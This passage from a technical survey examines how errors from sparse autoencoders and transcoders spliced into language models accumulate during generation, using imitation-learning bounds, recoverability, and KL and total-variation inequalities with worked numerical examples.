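The transcoders trained on clean inputs perform very well when tested on clean inputs, but the surrogate's loss more than doubles once errors can propagate. Transcoders trained with propagating errors do badly on clean inputs, which is more surprising because clean inputs should make the task easier. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learn to compensate for the particular mistakes of earlier transcoders, which are absent when the inputs are clean. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same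 pattern.

A transcoder can also match an MLP's outputs on clean inputs but respond differently when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, describes this response and determines how error from earlier layers passes through. If the second transcoder in the example doubled changes in its input instead of passing them on unchanged, the final error would be 0.7, but every clean-input score would stay the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3 4B. The Jacobians matched well mainly for features that line up with a single MLP neuron.

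The paper's own method, which splits the model's weight matrices into small parts and uses only some of them on each input, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders did better when the training and test protocols matched. Bushnaq and colleagues have an interest in how their method compares with transcoders, but the mismatch result doesn't depend on that comparison because it involves only transcoders. A bigger limitation is that the paper tested only one small model. Most published transcoders are also trained to reproduce each MLP's output, which gives them less opportunity to learn to compensate.

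### Damage from several layers at once

It would be convenient if researchers could test each layer separately and add up the results. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *RESAE*, measure how far this fails. For a set of layers $S$, they subtract the sum of the single-layer increases in loss from the joint increase:

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S}\Delta_{\{\ell\}}$$

They call this difference overinteraction. It is zero in the two-layer example, where everything is linear (0.5 − 0.4 − 0.1). With ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, it was strongly negative, especially when few features were active. The joint damage was smaller than the sum, probably because the SAEs lose some of the same information, which the sum counts several times. With Goodfire's single-layer transcoders, the joint damage tended to be slightly larger than the sum. It was 0.56 to 0.99, while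 four times the average single-layer damage is 0.52 to 0.76. Adding up single-layer scores can therefore overestimate or underestimate the joint damage.

Poduval and colleagues also propose SAEs that encode only the part of an activation that a linear map from the previous selected layer cannot predict. They spliced these into all four layers with 320 active features per layer and clean inputs, meaning that each SAE received the correct activation whatever the earlier ones produced. The loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398. Letting errors propagate made the results worse, and at the lowest feature counts the new SAEs did worse than ordinary ones. The authors call clean-input replacement "teacher-forced", but both protocols are teacher-forced in the sense used here, since the tokens come from fixed text.

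Accumulated error doesn't always ruin the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders for FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image in four denoising steps. With all 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, the surrogate produced qualitatively the same images as the original on the same prompts. Small errors may matter less in images than in text, however, because slight changes to every pixel are hard to see, while a small shift in logits can change a word.

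### Early and late splices

The damage from a single splice can vary greatly with how much of the network comes after it. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced SAEs into the 32-layer Llama-3-8B one layer at a time. They report KL in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

| Layer of the splice | KL from original (bits) | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
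| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% |

When spliced in at layer 4, the surrogate almost never ranks the same token first as the original model. On HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The original model scored 63%, and the splice at layer 30 scored 58%.

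The pattern could mean that early SAEs are worse, or that early errors have more layers in which to grow. To separate the two explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the true activation and its reconstruction through the next $h$ layers and measured how far they had diverged. For splices at layers 4 and 8, some divergence was present at the start and became severe within one or two layers. For layers 12 to 20, it started lower but built up over longer distances. From layer 24 on, it started low and stayed nearly flat. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. If only the number of remaining layers mattered, the divergence after one or two layers would have been about the same at every splice layer.

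These figures probably overstate the damage from a splice in normal use. To make the SAEs comparable, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest features per token in each one. The Llama SAEs had been trained with 192, so the test discarded two thirds of the features they normally use. The GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs had not been trained with a top-k rule. This restriction may hurt the early-layer SAEs more than the late ones, which would make the trend across layers in the table partly an artefact. The contexts were also only 32 tokens long, which leaves little room for error to accumulate across positions.

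GPT-2 small showed a much flatter pattern. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared its layers by an upper bound on the original model's loss, which they calculate from the surrogate's loss and the gap between the two. The bounds for splices at layers 0 to 10 were close together. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers and its SAEs came from a different source, so we can't tell which difference explains the flatter pattern. Researchers should measure the effect of depth for each model and set of SAEs.

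### Contexts longer than those in training

Replacements can also fail at positions absent from their training data. One set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on sequences of 128 tokens, worked reasonably well up to about that length. Beyond it, the reconstruction error, the number of active features and the increase in loss rose steeply, especially in early layers. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the SAEs' training data did not include the vectors for later positions. This probably explains the failure at the first layer but only part of the failure in later layers.

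Other SAEs have degraded much less beyond their training length. *Llama Scope* (2024) takes SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that were trained on 1,024-token sequences and tests them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The degradation levelled off towards the end. Llama encodes position inside attention instead of adding a vector for each position, which may partly explain why these SAEs degraded less. However, the 12% figure measures reconstruction error rather than KL, and the SAEs were tested one at a time.

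Reconstruction error also varies with position within the training length. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports this for SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. Error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. For SAEs on attention outputs, it was essentially flat after 100 tokens, while for those on the residual stream it kept rising and levelled off more gradually. For those on MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly.

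Extreme activations can also distort comparisons between context lengths. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests a released SAE for Pythia-160m in contexts of different lengths. The fraction of variance unexplained rose from 0.024 at 128 tokens to 0.119 at 2,049 because the single direction dominated by extreme activations, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly, accounted for 88% of the variance in the short contexts and only 33% in the long ones. Outside that direction, the unexplained fraction fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178. The increase in KL at each position would be a better measure.

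Each new token lengthens the context, so generation reaches late positions. If a surrogate continues a 100-token prompt for 4,000 tokens, 99% of the generated tokens are beyond position 128, and 77% are beyond position 1,024. An SAE that fails at those positions will produce an error that, like compounding error, grows with the length of the text. Unlike compounding error, this growth would also appear on a fixed text of the same length.

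### Isolating token feedback

Researchers can rule out these other causes by testing on fixed text under the same conditions as generation. They should replace all the intended layers together and let errors propagate. The splice should stay active at every position, including the prompt, because keys and values computed without it would be more accurate than those the surrogate will use during generation. Researchers should also test on contexts as long as the texts the surrogate will write, and report KL by position as well as on average.

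The best fixed text for separating the two kinds of error is a sample from the original model, generated from the same prompts the surrogate will receive. If the surrogate's KL at position 3,000 is 0.2 nats on the original's text and 0.5 nats on its own, the extra 0.3 nats must come from the tokens the surrogate chose, apart from sampling noise, because the layers, positions and context length are the same in both measurements.

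## What a per-step disagreement rate guarantees

Suppose a surrogate is tested on samples from the original model and chooses a different token at 1% of positions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a general limit on how badly a learner that imitates an expert can do. For a surrogate writing its own text, this limit grows with the square of the number of tokens generated. The limit is easy to derive, and the derivation shows which measurements are required to apply it.

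### The quadratic bound

Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the two models choose different tokens at step $t$ when the original generated all the earlier tokens, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps. If both models decode greedily, $\varepsilon$ is one minus the top-1 agreement on the original's greedy text. If they sample, $\varepsilon$ is the average total variation on the original's sampled text, because total variation is the probability that coupled draws differ.

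We also assign each token a cost between 0 and 1. For example, the cost could be 1 for every off-topic token, or 1 for every token the original would not have chosen in the same context. $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ tokens. The bound holds for any such cost, so a researcher doesn't have to choose one in advance.

Now let both models continue the same prompt, with their random draws coupled if they sample.

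1. Up to the first disagreement, the two texts are identical. The surrogate is therefore still reading text that the original also wrote, and the measured rates apply.
2. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. If the rate is the same at every step, the probability that the texts have separated by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$.
3. Before the texts separate, they cost the same. Afterwards the surrogate is in contexts that the test did not cover, so we have to allow for the worst, an extra cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step. That is $T-t+1$ steps.

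Adding up over all the places where the first disagreement could come gives

$$J(\text{surrogate}) - J(\text{original}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first error can occur, and the other from the number of steps that remain after it. If the rate is the same at every step, the first sum equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is a little over half of $T^2\varepsilon$.

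The excess can reach the full $T^2\varepsilon$ if all the disagreement falls on the first token. Swamy (2026) shows this in *Efficient Interactive Learning* with a small decision problem called Cliff. The expert moves along a row of states, and one wrong action leads to a state with no exit. A learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon T$ at the first step and never again has an average error rate of $\varepsilon$, but its expected total loss is $\varepsilon T \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon$.

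With $T = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, if all the disagreement falls on the first token, that token has a 20% chance of being wrong and the expected cost is 4. If the same 20% chance fell on the last token, the expected cost would be at most 0.2. The disagreement rate at each position is therefore more informative than the average.

### A loop after one wrong token

A surrogate can come close to the worst case even when its error rate is the same at every step. For example, a surrogate reading the original's text might pick the original's token 99% of the time and "soup" the other 1%. Once it has made that error, it writes "soup" forever, as in "The soup was cold so he soup soup soup soup". Under teacher forcing, the loop never starts and the surrogate scores 99%.

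If each token of the loop adds 1 to the loss and the original model never loops, the expected loss is the sum of $1-0.99^t$ over the $T$ steps.

| Tokens generated ($T$) | Chance of entering the loop | Expected tokens in the loop | $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$ | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 100 | 63% | 37 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 200 | 87% | 114 | 201 | 400 |
| 2,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,901 | 20,010 | 40,000 |

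At 20 tokens, the first-error sum of 2.1 is almost exactly right for this surrogate. At 200 tokens the sum is 201, which exceeds the 200 errors in a text where every token is wrong, so it no longer rules anything out. In general, the sum reaches this point at about $2/\varepsilon$ tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues, Goodfire, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (for their best Llama splice) reported agreement of only 50 to 67% between surrogate and original. Even if these rates held on the original model's own text, the bound would be useless after four to six tokens. The surrogates may stay close to the original for longer, but these agreement rates don't guarantee it.

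Real language models also fall into loops, although the "soup" surrogate is an extreme case. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, generated text with a small version of GPT-2 and measured the share of four-token sequences that repeated earlier ones. The share was 0.90 with greedy decoding and 0.19 with ordinary sampling. GPT-2 is an old model, so these figures are probably too high for current models.

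Research on self-driving cars suggests how a learner that scores well in testing could still get stuck repeating an action. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns from a human driver when to brake. The driver's previous action almost always predicts the next one, because someone who is braking usually keeps braking for a while. A learner that relies on this pattern does well on recorded drives, but when it brakes by mistake on the road, that braking becomes the previous action and it keeps braking. A surrogate that relied too heavily on recent tokens could get stuck in the same way, because recent tokens are also good predictors in ordinary text.

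More data doesn't necessarily help. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter in a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, describes a learner that steers a car in a video game. The learner's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which rules out overfitting. It still left the track three or four times per lap, and training on more recorded driving didn't stop this.

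Errors can also partly cancel. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ when it reads correct earlier outputs makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12$$

mistakes on average when it reads its own. The same formula describes a sequence of zeros and ones in which each error flips all later outputs until another error flips them back. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives 1.9 mistakes at 20 steps and 76 at 200, compared with 114 for the loop. For short sequences the growth is quadratic, as in the loop, but in the long run only half of the outputs are wrong.

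### The chance of any difference

The second step of the derivation shows that the two texts differ somewhere with probability at most $T\varepsilon$, the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. This bound is linear in $T$. The quadratic bound applies to the cost summed over all tokens.

*A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, by Syed and Schapire, separately bounds how many sequences contain a disagreement and how much reward each of those sequences can lose. The proof assumes that, at each of $T$ steps, the learner's policy matches the expert's in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states. At most a fraction $T\varepsilon$ of the expert's sequences then contain a state where the two policies differ. If the maximum reward per step is 1, each such sequence can lose at most $T$ in reward, so the expected loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

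The linear bound is the right one when each text gets a single score. If a researcher has the original and the surrogate solve the same problems and scores only the final answers, each text counts as right or wrong, regardless of length, and the two accuracies can differ by at most $T\varepsilon$. At a 1% disagreement rate and 20 tokens, this bound is 20 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most 5 points after 2,000 tokens, the models would have to agree at 99.9975% of positions.

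Foster and colleagues state that, in general, the gap in total reward between two policies is at most the range of the total reward multiplied by the probability that the policies ever disagree. They also prove that this probability is the same whether one checks the learner's choices along the expert's trajectory or the expert's choices along the learner's. With greedy decoding, this follows because both models produce the same text up to their first disagreement.

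But the number of disagreements can depend greatly on which model writes the text. The "soup" surrogate disagrees with the original twice on average over 200 tokens of the original's text, but about 114 times over 200 tokens of its own, if the original would never continue the loop.

Once a surrogate has a fixed disagreement rate, its worst-case error is still quadratic in the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, by Foster and colleagues, shows that with the usual log loss and a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations a learner needs can grow only linearly with the horizon, even when every step carries a reward. But that result is about how much data it takes to make disagreement rare. It also mainly concerns learners that can represent the expert exactly, which a sparse replacement probably can't.

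*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) mixes up the two quantities. The paper is about distillation, the training of a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It assumes that the total variation between student and teacher, averaged over the teacher's contexts, is at most $\varepsilon$ per step. It then states that the total variation between whole texts of $L$ steps grows quadratically in the worst case, and later that it is at least of order $L^2\varepsilon$.

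The total variation between the texts is at most $L\varepsilon$, so $L^2\varepsilon$ is too large. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 20$, the total variation is at most 0.02, but $L^2\varepsilon$ is 0.4. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same $L$, $L^2\varepsilon$ is 4, which is impossible because total variation never exceeds 1.

The mistake comes from the choice of contexts in the proof. Wang and colleagues split the difference between whole texts into one term per step and average each term over the student's contexts, where their assumption gives no limit. They could equally have averaged over the teacher's contexts, where the assumption limits each term to at most $\varepsilon$ and the sum to at most $L\varepsilon$. Only the sum of per-step differences on the student's contexts can grow quadratically, and that sum may be far larger than the difference between whole texts. The error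 doesn't affect their experiments, in which their training method improved reasoning performance by about 3% on average.

### When the original can recover

The quadratic bound assumes that a single wrong token can ruin everything after it. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for cases where the damage is limited. Suppose the surrogate writes a wrong token and the original then takes over for the rest of the text. Let $u$, the recoverability, be the most that one such token can add to the total cost. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the disagreement rate on the surrogate's own contexts. Then

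$$J(\text{surrogate}) - J(\text{original}) \le u\,T\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

The proof uses a series of mixed texts. The original model writes all of the first text. In each later text, the surrogate writes one more token at the start before the original takes over, until the surrogate writes the whole text. The total excess is the sum of the changes in cost from each text to the next.

Two neighbouring texts differ only in which model generates token $t$. The surrogate generates everything before it, and the original generates everything after it. The cost stays the same if both models would choose the same token there, and rises by at most $u$ otherwise. The expected number of positions where the models disagree is $T\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$, so the total expected increase in cost is at most $uT\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$.

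If the cost is the number of disagreements, $u$ is 1, because the original never disagrees with itself. The bound then only restates that the number of disagreements is $T$ times their rate. It becomes informative when the cost is something else, such as the number of wrong statements or of tokens generated in a loop.

The "soup" surrogate shows how the bound depends on both $u$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. Suppose first that the original, given "The soup was cold so he soup", would continue with a normal sentence. A wrong token then adds 1 to the cost if the original takes over, so $u = 1$. But the surrogate disagrees with the original at every token of the loop, so $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is 57% over 200 tokens. The bound is $1 \times 200 \times 0.57 = 114$, which is exactly the expected cost.

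Now suppose a single stray "soup" would send the original into the same loop. The surrogate's text is the same as before, but the surrogate now disagrees with the original only once, when the loop begins. The disagreement rate on the surrogate's own text is 0.43%, lower than the 1% on the original's text. Recoverability is as bad as it can be, because a wrong first token puts all 200 tokens in the loop. The bound is therefore about 173.

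A low disagreement rate on the surrogate's own text therefore does not show that the text is good. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, make the same point with the example of a car on a cliff road. Once the learner has driven over the edge, it can easily match the expert, because the expert would also go straight from there.

Arora and colleagues put the total error in generated text between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$, and describe the lower end as the case in which errors don't accumulate. The second loop is also a counterexample to this lower bound, because the surrogate disagrees with the original 0.87 times on average, although $T\varepsilon$ is 2. Errors can become rarer on the surrogate's text if that text is easy to predict. The upper bound needs care too, because they measure $\varepsilon$ by KL divergence,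 which can be smaller than the probability of disagreement.

The better bound depends on three quantities, $T$, $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ and $u$. The researcher chooses $T$ and can measure $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ by running the original model over the surrogate's text. Training methods such as DAgger try to reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. The third quantity, $u$, is unknown and depends on the original model and the cost, but not on how good the surrogate is. If $u$ is a small constant, the excess grows linearly with length at a given $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$. If $u$ is close to $T$, the surrogate's error rate has to shrink as the text gets longer.

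Swamy describes recoverability as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. This number is small, for example, if the expert soon reaches the states it would have reached without the mistake. A car can steer back to the middle of the road, but a language model can't delete a token it has written, so the mistake stays in its context. It can recover only in the sense that its later text is as good as it would otherwise have been.

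Recoverability depends on what we count as a cost, and Swamy stresses that it does not depend on the expert alone. A misspelt word probably does little harm to the rest of a text, while a wrong digit early in a calculation can spoil every later line unless the model notices it. Reasoning models that stop, write "wait" and check their work may have a lower $u$ for such errors than models that don't.

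Researchers could estimate how much a wrong token typically harms a text by adapting a procedure that Ross and Bagnell use for training. Ross and Bagnell let the learner act up to a random time, try one action, then hand control to the expert and score the run from that action on. With a surrogate, researchers would let it write up to a random position where it disagrees with the original, append its token, and have the original finish the text. They would then compare this text with one in which the original takes over one token earlier.

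With greedy decoding, the average difference in cost multiplied by the expected number of disagreements equals the actual excess rather than a bound on it, because the sum over mixed texts is exact. The average doesn't give $u$, which is a maximum, and the sample could easily miss a rare token that ruins the whole text.

The effects of even a serious mistake may fade before the end of the text. *An Invitation to Imitation* suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake can propagate. If the surrogate always recovered within 20 tokens, a text of 2,000 tokens would behave roughly like 100 separate texts of 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ throughout, the first-error sum would then be about 210 tokens instead of 20,010. That is still a tenth of the text, but it is a meaningful limit, whereas 20,010 is more than the text's whole length.

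The bound with $u$ can also be too pessimistic. Swamy points out that it depends on how well the expert would perform in the learner's states, even if the learner performs well there by itself. A surrogate might write a strange phrase and continue sensibly, while the original model would continue badly after the same phrase. Then $u$ would be high even though the surrogate's own text stays sensible.

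### Scores on corpus text

The quadratic bound requires the disagreement rate on contexts the original generates, and the bound with $u$ requires the rate on contexts the surrogate generates. A corpus score measures neither, so the derivation fails at its first step. In principle, a surrogate could match the original on every page of a web corpus and still disagree with it at the first token of a chat answer.

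A corpus score can still support a bound if the contexts are similar enough. Spencer and colleagues express similarity between the learner's and the expert's states as a density ratio. Suppose that no context is more than $C$ times as common in the surrogate's text as in the original's. A disagreement can then be at most $C$ times as frequent, so $\varepsilon_{\text{own}} \le C\varepsilon$, and

$$J(\text{surrogate}) - J(\text{original}) \le \min\big(u\,T\,C\,\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon\big)$$

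The same step works when the disagreement rate is measured on corpus contexts. Call this rate $\varepsilon_{\text{corpus}}$. If no context is more than $C_1$ times as common in the original's text as in the corpus, the excess is at most $T^2 C_1\varepsilon_{\text{corpus}}$. If no context is more than $C_2$ times as common in the surrogate's text as in the corpus, the excess is at most $u\,T\,C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{corpus}}$.

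For language these ratios are rarely small, because the probability of a context is a product with one factor per token. Suppose the original uses a certain phrasing more often than the corpus does, so that each token of it is 1.1 times as probable in the original's text as in the corpus. After 49 tokens the ratio is above 100. If $\varepsilon_{\text{corpus}}$ is 1%, the limit on the original's disagreement rate is then above 100%, which makes it uninformative.

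Under greedy decoding, the original model produces only one text for a given prompt. Once the surrogate picks a different token, it is in a context that the original never produces, so the ratio of that context's probability under the surrogate to its probability under the original is infinite. Spencer and colleagues call the case where this ratio is infinite and the learner cannot represent the expert the "hard" regime. They argue that compounding error is unavoidable in the worst case in this regime unless the expert can correct the learner in states the learner reaches. With ordinary sampling, the ratio is finite because softmax gives every token some probability, but it may be very large.

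Total variation gives a second condition, which doesn't require a limit on every context. Because a disagreement rate lies between 0 and 1, the rate on the original's text is at most the rate on the corpus plus the total variation distance between the two sets of contexts. If that distance were 0.05 and the corpus rate were 1%, the rate on the original's text could be as high as 6%. At 20 tokens, $T^2\varepsilon$ would then rise from 4 to 24, which is more than the maximum possible error for the whole text.

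The total variation distance between the original model's contexts and corpus contexts is probably much larger than 0.05 in practice. If a classifier can tell them apart with 90% accuracy, given equal numbers of each, the distance is at least 0.8.

Both conditions guard against the worst case, in which the surrogate's errors are concentrated in the contexts that the corpus lacks. If its errors are largely unrelated to who wrote the text, the corpus rate is a fair estimate. But Engels and colleagues found that large reconstruction errors recur in particular contexts, so researchers should use samples from the original model to check whether the error rate changes.

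## What a per-token KL guarantees

Researchers who test a surrogate on the original model's own samples can record the per-token KL as well as the disagreement rate. The average per-token KL multiplied by the number of tokens equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole texts. This total holds exactly for free-running generation, even though the test uses only teacher forcing. It limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two models, but the limit is very weak once the total reaches a few nats.

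### The chain rule

Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the original and the surrogate write a given text of $T$ tokens after a prompt. If $c_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t-1$ tokens, then

$$P(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t\mid c_t), \qquad Q(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(w_t\mid c_t)$$

1. The logarithm turns the products into sums, so $\ln\frac{P}{Q}$ for a text is the sum of $\ln\frac{p(w_t\mid c_t)}{q(w_t\mid c_t)}$ over its tokens.
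2. Now average over texts that the original samples. The average of $\ln\frac{P}{Q}$ is, by definition, the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$.
3. In the sum, hold each context fixed and average over the next token first. The original draws that token from $p(\cdot\mid c_t)$, so the average is the KL divergence at that context.

This gives the chain rule for KL:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim P}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\big] = T\kappa$$

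where $\kappa$ is the per-token KL on the original's contexts.

We can check this on texts of two tokens:

| Context | Original | Surrogate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soup was | cold 0.5, hot 0.5 | cold 0.6, hot 0.4 | 0.020 |
| The soup was cold | so 0.8, but 0.2 | so 0.8, but 0.2 | 0 |
| The soup was hot | so 0.5, but 0.5 | so 0.9, but 0.1 | 0.511 |

The original writes "hot" half the time, so the sum is 0.020 + 0.5 × 0.511, or 0.276 nats. The four possible texts ("cold so", "cold but", "hot so" and "hot but") have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.25 under the original and 0.48, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.04 under the surrogate. The KL divergence between these two distributions is also 0.276 nats.

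Teacher forcing never feeds the surrogate its own output, but it still gives the exact probability that the surrogate would write a given text. For example, the probability that the surrogate writes "hot but" is its probability of "hot" times its probability of "but" after "hot", and teacher forcing on "hot but" computes both numbers.

The identity holds only for the distributions that the models actually sample from. Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities, so the KL must be computed from the sharpened ones. If the surrogate decodes greedily, it gives every token but one a probability of zero, and the KL is infinite if the original can choose a different token. Rohatgi and colleagues note that KL can be infinite even when two distributions are almost identical by other measures. For texts of varying length, $T$ is the average length, provided that $\kappa$ is an average over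 all tokens pooled across texts.

### From the total to an outcome

Suppose we score each text between 0 and 1, for example by whether its final answer is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues state that the largest gap in average score, over all such ways of scoring, equals the total variation between $P$ and $Q$. To bound the gap for every way of scoring at once, we therefore need to convert KL into total variation.

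Take any event, such as a correct answer, and let its probability be $a$ under the original and $b$ under the surrogate. Sorting the texts into those with the event and those without it can only lower the KL, so

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; \text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The left side is at least $2(a-b)^2$. To see this, hold $b$ fixed and subtract $2(a-b)^2$ from the left side. The difference and its slope are both zero at $a=b$, and its second derivative, $\frac{1}{a(1-a)}-4$, is never negative. Since total variation is the largest value of $|a-b|$, this proves Pinsker's inequality:

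$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's limit exceeds 1 and excludes nothing. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality always stays below 1 and is the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{1-e^{-\text{KL}(P\|Q)}}$$

Its proof uses the overlap $B=\sum\sqrt{PQ}$, summed over all texts. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $\text{TV}\le\sqrt{1-B^2}$. Jensen's inequality gives $\text{KL}\ge-2\ln B$, so $B^2\ge e^{-\text{KL}}$.

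Here are the results for two surrogates that write 200 tokens. The last two rows use the single-event inequality directly, because it gives a tighter bound when we know how often the original model produces the event.

| | 0.002 nats per token | 0.02 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| KL over 200 tokens | 0.4 | 4 |
| Pinsker's limit on total variation | 0.45 | 1.41 (no limit) |
| Bretagnolle-Huber limit | 0.57 | 0.99 |
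| Lowest possible accuracy if the original scores 90% | 48% | 0.8% |
| Largest share of texts with a behaviour the original never shows | 33% | 98% |

At 0.002 nats per token, the guarantee is loose but still meaningful. At 0.02, it rules out almost nothing. A KL of 0.02 nats per token means that the surrogate gives each of the original's tokens about 2% less probability than the original does, in the geometric mean. Over 200 tokens, these reductions multiply, so the surrogate gives the whole text only about 2% of the probability that the original gives it.

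It is unclear whether published surrogates have a per-token KL low enough to give a useful guarantee. Chen and colleagues adapted Gemma 2 models, and the smallest increase in loss they reached was 0.01 nats, measured on corpus text with an SAE at a single layer. If the per-token KL on the original model's text were also 0.01 nats, the total KL over 200 tokens would be 2 nats, and total variation could be as high as 0.93.

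Pinsker's limit for a whole text is $\sqrt{T\kappa/2}$, which grows with the square root of the length, while the limit from adding up disagreement rates grows linearly. A per-token KL of 0.002 allows an average disagreement rate of up to 3.2%. Over 200 tokens, these rates add up to 6.3, which excludes nothing because a difference in probability can't exceed 1. Applying Pinsker's inequality to the whole text gives a limit of 0.45. Guarantees for long texts still require a very low KL. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a difference of at most 5 percentage points after 2,000 tokens, the total KL can be at most 0.005 nats, or 0.0000025 nats per token.

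The KL from original to surrogate also does not depend on what the surrogate writes after it departs from the original's text. Suppose again that the surrogate picks the original's token 99% of the time and otherwise starts repeating "soup" forever, and that the original decodes greedily. The per-token KL on the original's text is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01, and the total over 200 tokens is 2.01 nats. The chance that the surrogate enters the loop, making its text differ from the original's, is exactly $1-e^{-2.01}$, or 87%. The KL would be the same if the surrogate wrote one wrong word and then carried on sensibly. If the error measure counts every bad token, as in the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, the total variation has to be multiplied by $T$.

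### Averages over other contexts

Step 3 of the derivation requires the original model to have generated the context as well as the next token. The identity fails on a corpus because someone else wrote the context. Suppose only 10% of corpus sentences continue "The soup was" with "hot". The average KL over corpus contexts then adds up to 0.020 + 0.1 × 0.511, or 0.071 nats, about a quarter of the true 0.276. If the corpus always continued with "cold", the total would be 0.020.

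The increase in cross-entropy on corpus text does have an exact meaning for whole texts, but a different one. If $D$ is the distribution of corpus texts, the increase summed over $T$ tokens equals

$$\text{KL}(D\,\|\,Q) - \text{KL}(D\,\|\,P)$$

This compares how well the two models predict the corpus, and two models can predict it equally well while writing very different texts.

The KL bound would hold, as the bound on disagreement rates does, if there were a limit on how much more common a context can be in the original's text than in the corpus, but for language such ratios are rarely small. The alternative condition, a small total variation distance between the two distributions of contexts, gives no bound on KL, because KL has no upper limit and a single very bad context can raise the average by any amount.

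Running the test on the surrogate's own text gives another exact identity, provided that the KL is reversed:

$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{c_t\sim Q}\big[\text{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\big]$$

In the two-token example, this is 0.167 nats. Total variation is symmetric, so both inequalities also apply to the reversed KL. A researcher who has measured both totals can use the smaller one. KL from original to surrogate is high when the surrogate rarely writes something the original often writes, while the reversed KL is high when the surrogate writes something the original almost never would, such as a loop. If the original can never write "soup soup", the reversed KL for the looping surrogate is infinite.

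One can easily mix the two by sampling from the surrogate but still computing the KL from original to surrogate. In the example this gives 0.020 + 0.4 × 0.511, or 0.225 nats, which is neither of the two divergences between whole texts. This figure can still show where the surrogate goes wrong, but it supports only a weaker bound on total variation, $T\sqrt{\kappa'/2}$, where $\kappa'$ is the mixed per-token average. The bound grows linearly with length and is already above 6 at 0.002 nats per token and 200 tokens.

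### Where the divergence falls

The same total KL can come from many harmless differences or from one that decides the outcome. Suppose a 200-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one digit, which the original gets right 90% of the time and the surrogate 48% of the time. If the two models assign the same probabilities at every other token, the total KL is 0.4 nats and the per-token average is 0.002. Another surrogate could have the same average because it chooses slightly differently between synonyms throughout, with no effect on accuracy.

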